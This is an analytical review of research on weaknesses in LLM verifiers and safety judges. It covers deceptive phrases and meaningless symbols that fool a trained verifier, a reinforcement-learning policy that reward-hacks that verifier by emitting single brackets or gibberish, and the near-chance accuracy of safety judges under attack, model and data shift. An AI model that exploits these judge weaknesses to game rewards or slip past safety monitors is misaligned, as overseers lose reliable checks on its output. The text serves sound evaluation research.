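Training on ordinary labelled answers doesn't reliably protect a judge from being fooled. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning, keeping only those whose verdict matched GPT-4o's. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, and the share of correct answers it recognised from 0.49 to 0.62. But it accepted deceptive opening phrases 35.0 per cent of the time, up from 21.7, and empty symbols 29.5 per cent of the time, up from 23.6. It accepted gibberish 10.6 per cent of the time, down from 20.8.

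Huang and colleagues conclude that the training made the verifier more fragile. But the two verifiers' prompts also differed, since only the trained verifier's included the question. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest this difference alone could raise false-positive rates.

The weakness mattered in reinforcement learning, where the trained verifier's rewards jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to write a single character, such as a bracket, or long stretches of meaningless text. Runs with the untrained verifier stayed stable, perhaps because the policy never found the answers that would have fooled that verifier.

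Another trained verifier, xVerify, gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1 per cent of the main kinds of deceptive answer, and in training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that deceptive text can steer a verifier's written reasoning before it reaches a verdict. That may be right, but answering directly is not enough to protect a judge, since Master-RM and Multi-sub RM also answer directly, and so did most of the prompted judges that Zhao and colleagues fooled.

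### Judges of harmful responses

Safety researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed test set, where agreement is often very high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that such tests leave out three kinds of distribution shift. Attack shift occurs when an attack changes the style of the responses, sometimes making them distorted and improbable. Model shift occurs when the responses come from a chatbot that wasn't used to check the judge. Data shift occurs when the subject matter changes, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

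The study used 100 harmful requests, four chatbots with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five methods: plain requests, two optimisation-based attacks, a sampling-based attack and one that uses a second language model. People rated 6,642 of the responses on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance, and the study counted the top three points as harmful. It compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges that other researchers had fine-tuned for safety. These judges are discriminators trained to separate harmful from harmless responses, which is a different task from separating human text from one generator's output.

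*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53 and 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. For one judge on one chatbot's responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem. The paper contrasts these results with the high agreement in earlier work, but it has no human labels for ordinary responses, so it doesn't measure how far the same judges' accuracy fell.

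The effect of an attack depended on the chatbot. For plain requests, one judge was 45 per cent accurate on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The balanced test set had about 137 responses for each of the 20 combinations of method and chatbot, so each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, and chance could explain part of the difference. Still, plain requests were among the hardest cases for Llama, and strange wording can't explain those errors because no attack had distorted the text.

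### Responses that had already fooled a judge

The study's choice of responses may explain much of the low accuracy. Labelling every response would have been too expensive, so people labelled only those that another safety judge had already flagged as harmful. They found 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful (22 per cent), and the other 78 per cent were harmless responses that the judge had wrongly flagged. (The paper prints these two percentages the wrong way round.)

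Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each catch 95 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flag 4 per cent of harmless ones. The second judge also flags three quarters of the harmless responses that the first one flags, but the two miss harmful responses independently. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, each judge is right 95.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose the test is still half harmful and half harmless, but includes only responses that the first judge flagged. The second judge classifies 95 per cent of the harmful responses correctly but only 25 per cent of the harmless ones, so its overall accuracy falls to 60 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though the chatbot, attack and subject are unchanged.

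The assumption of shared errors is realistic, so adding more judges is a weak defence. When three of the study's four judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was usually wrong too, and one judge was right in only 17 per cent of such cases. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding for nine leading general-purpose models, whose errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

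If training had left the scores undetermined, separately trained judges would often disagree, so this explanation also fits poorly with shared errors. The judges may instead rely on the same misleading cues, or define harm differently from the human labellers.

Selection also affects how researchers count successful attacks. A standard test counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses, and the sampling-based attack could make up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors are independent, 10,000 harmless responses would produce at least one false alarm 63 per cent of the time. In one of the study's comparisons, the sampling-based attack had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. This can happen even if the judge is as accurate on these responses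 as on others.

Accuracy also varied by request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70 per cent. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the study chose the requests by the judges' accuracy on the same data. The rest could reflect data shift, or it could mean that some requests are ambiguous and people would disagree about them too.

The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work or it complied only partially and with many warnings. A judge that checks for usable dangerous information would label many of these responses differently, however familiar the text was. Rewriting the judge's instructions may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose and safety-specific judges and found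 that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their existing definition.
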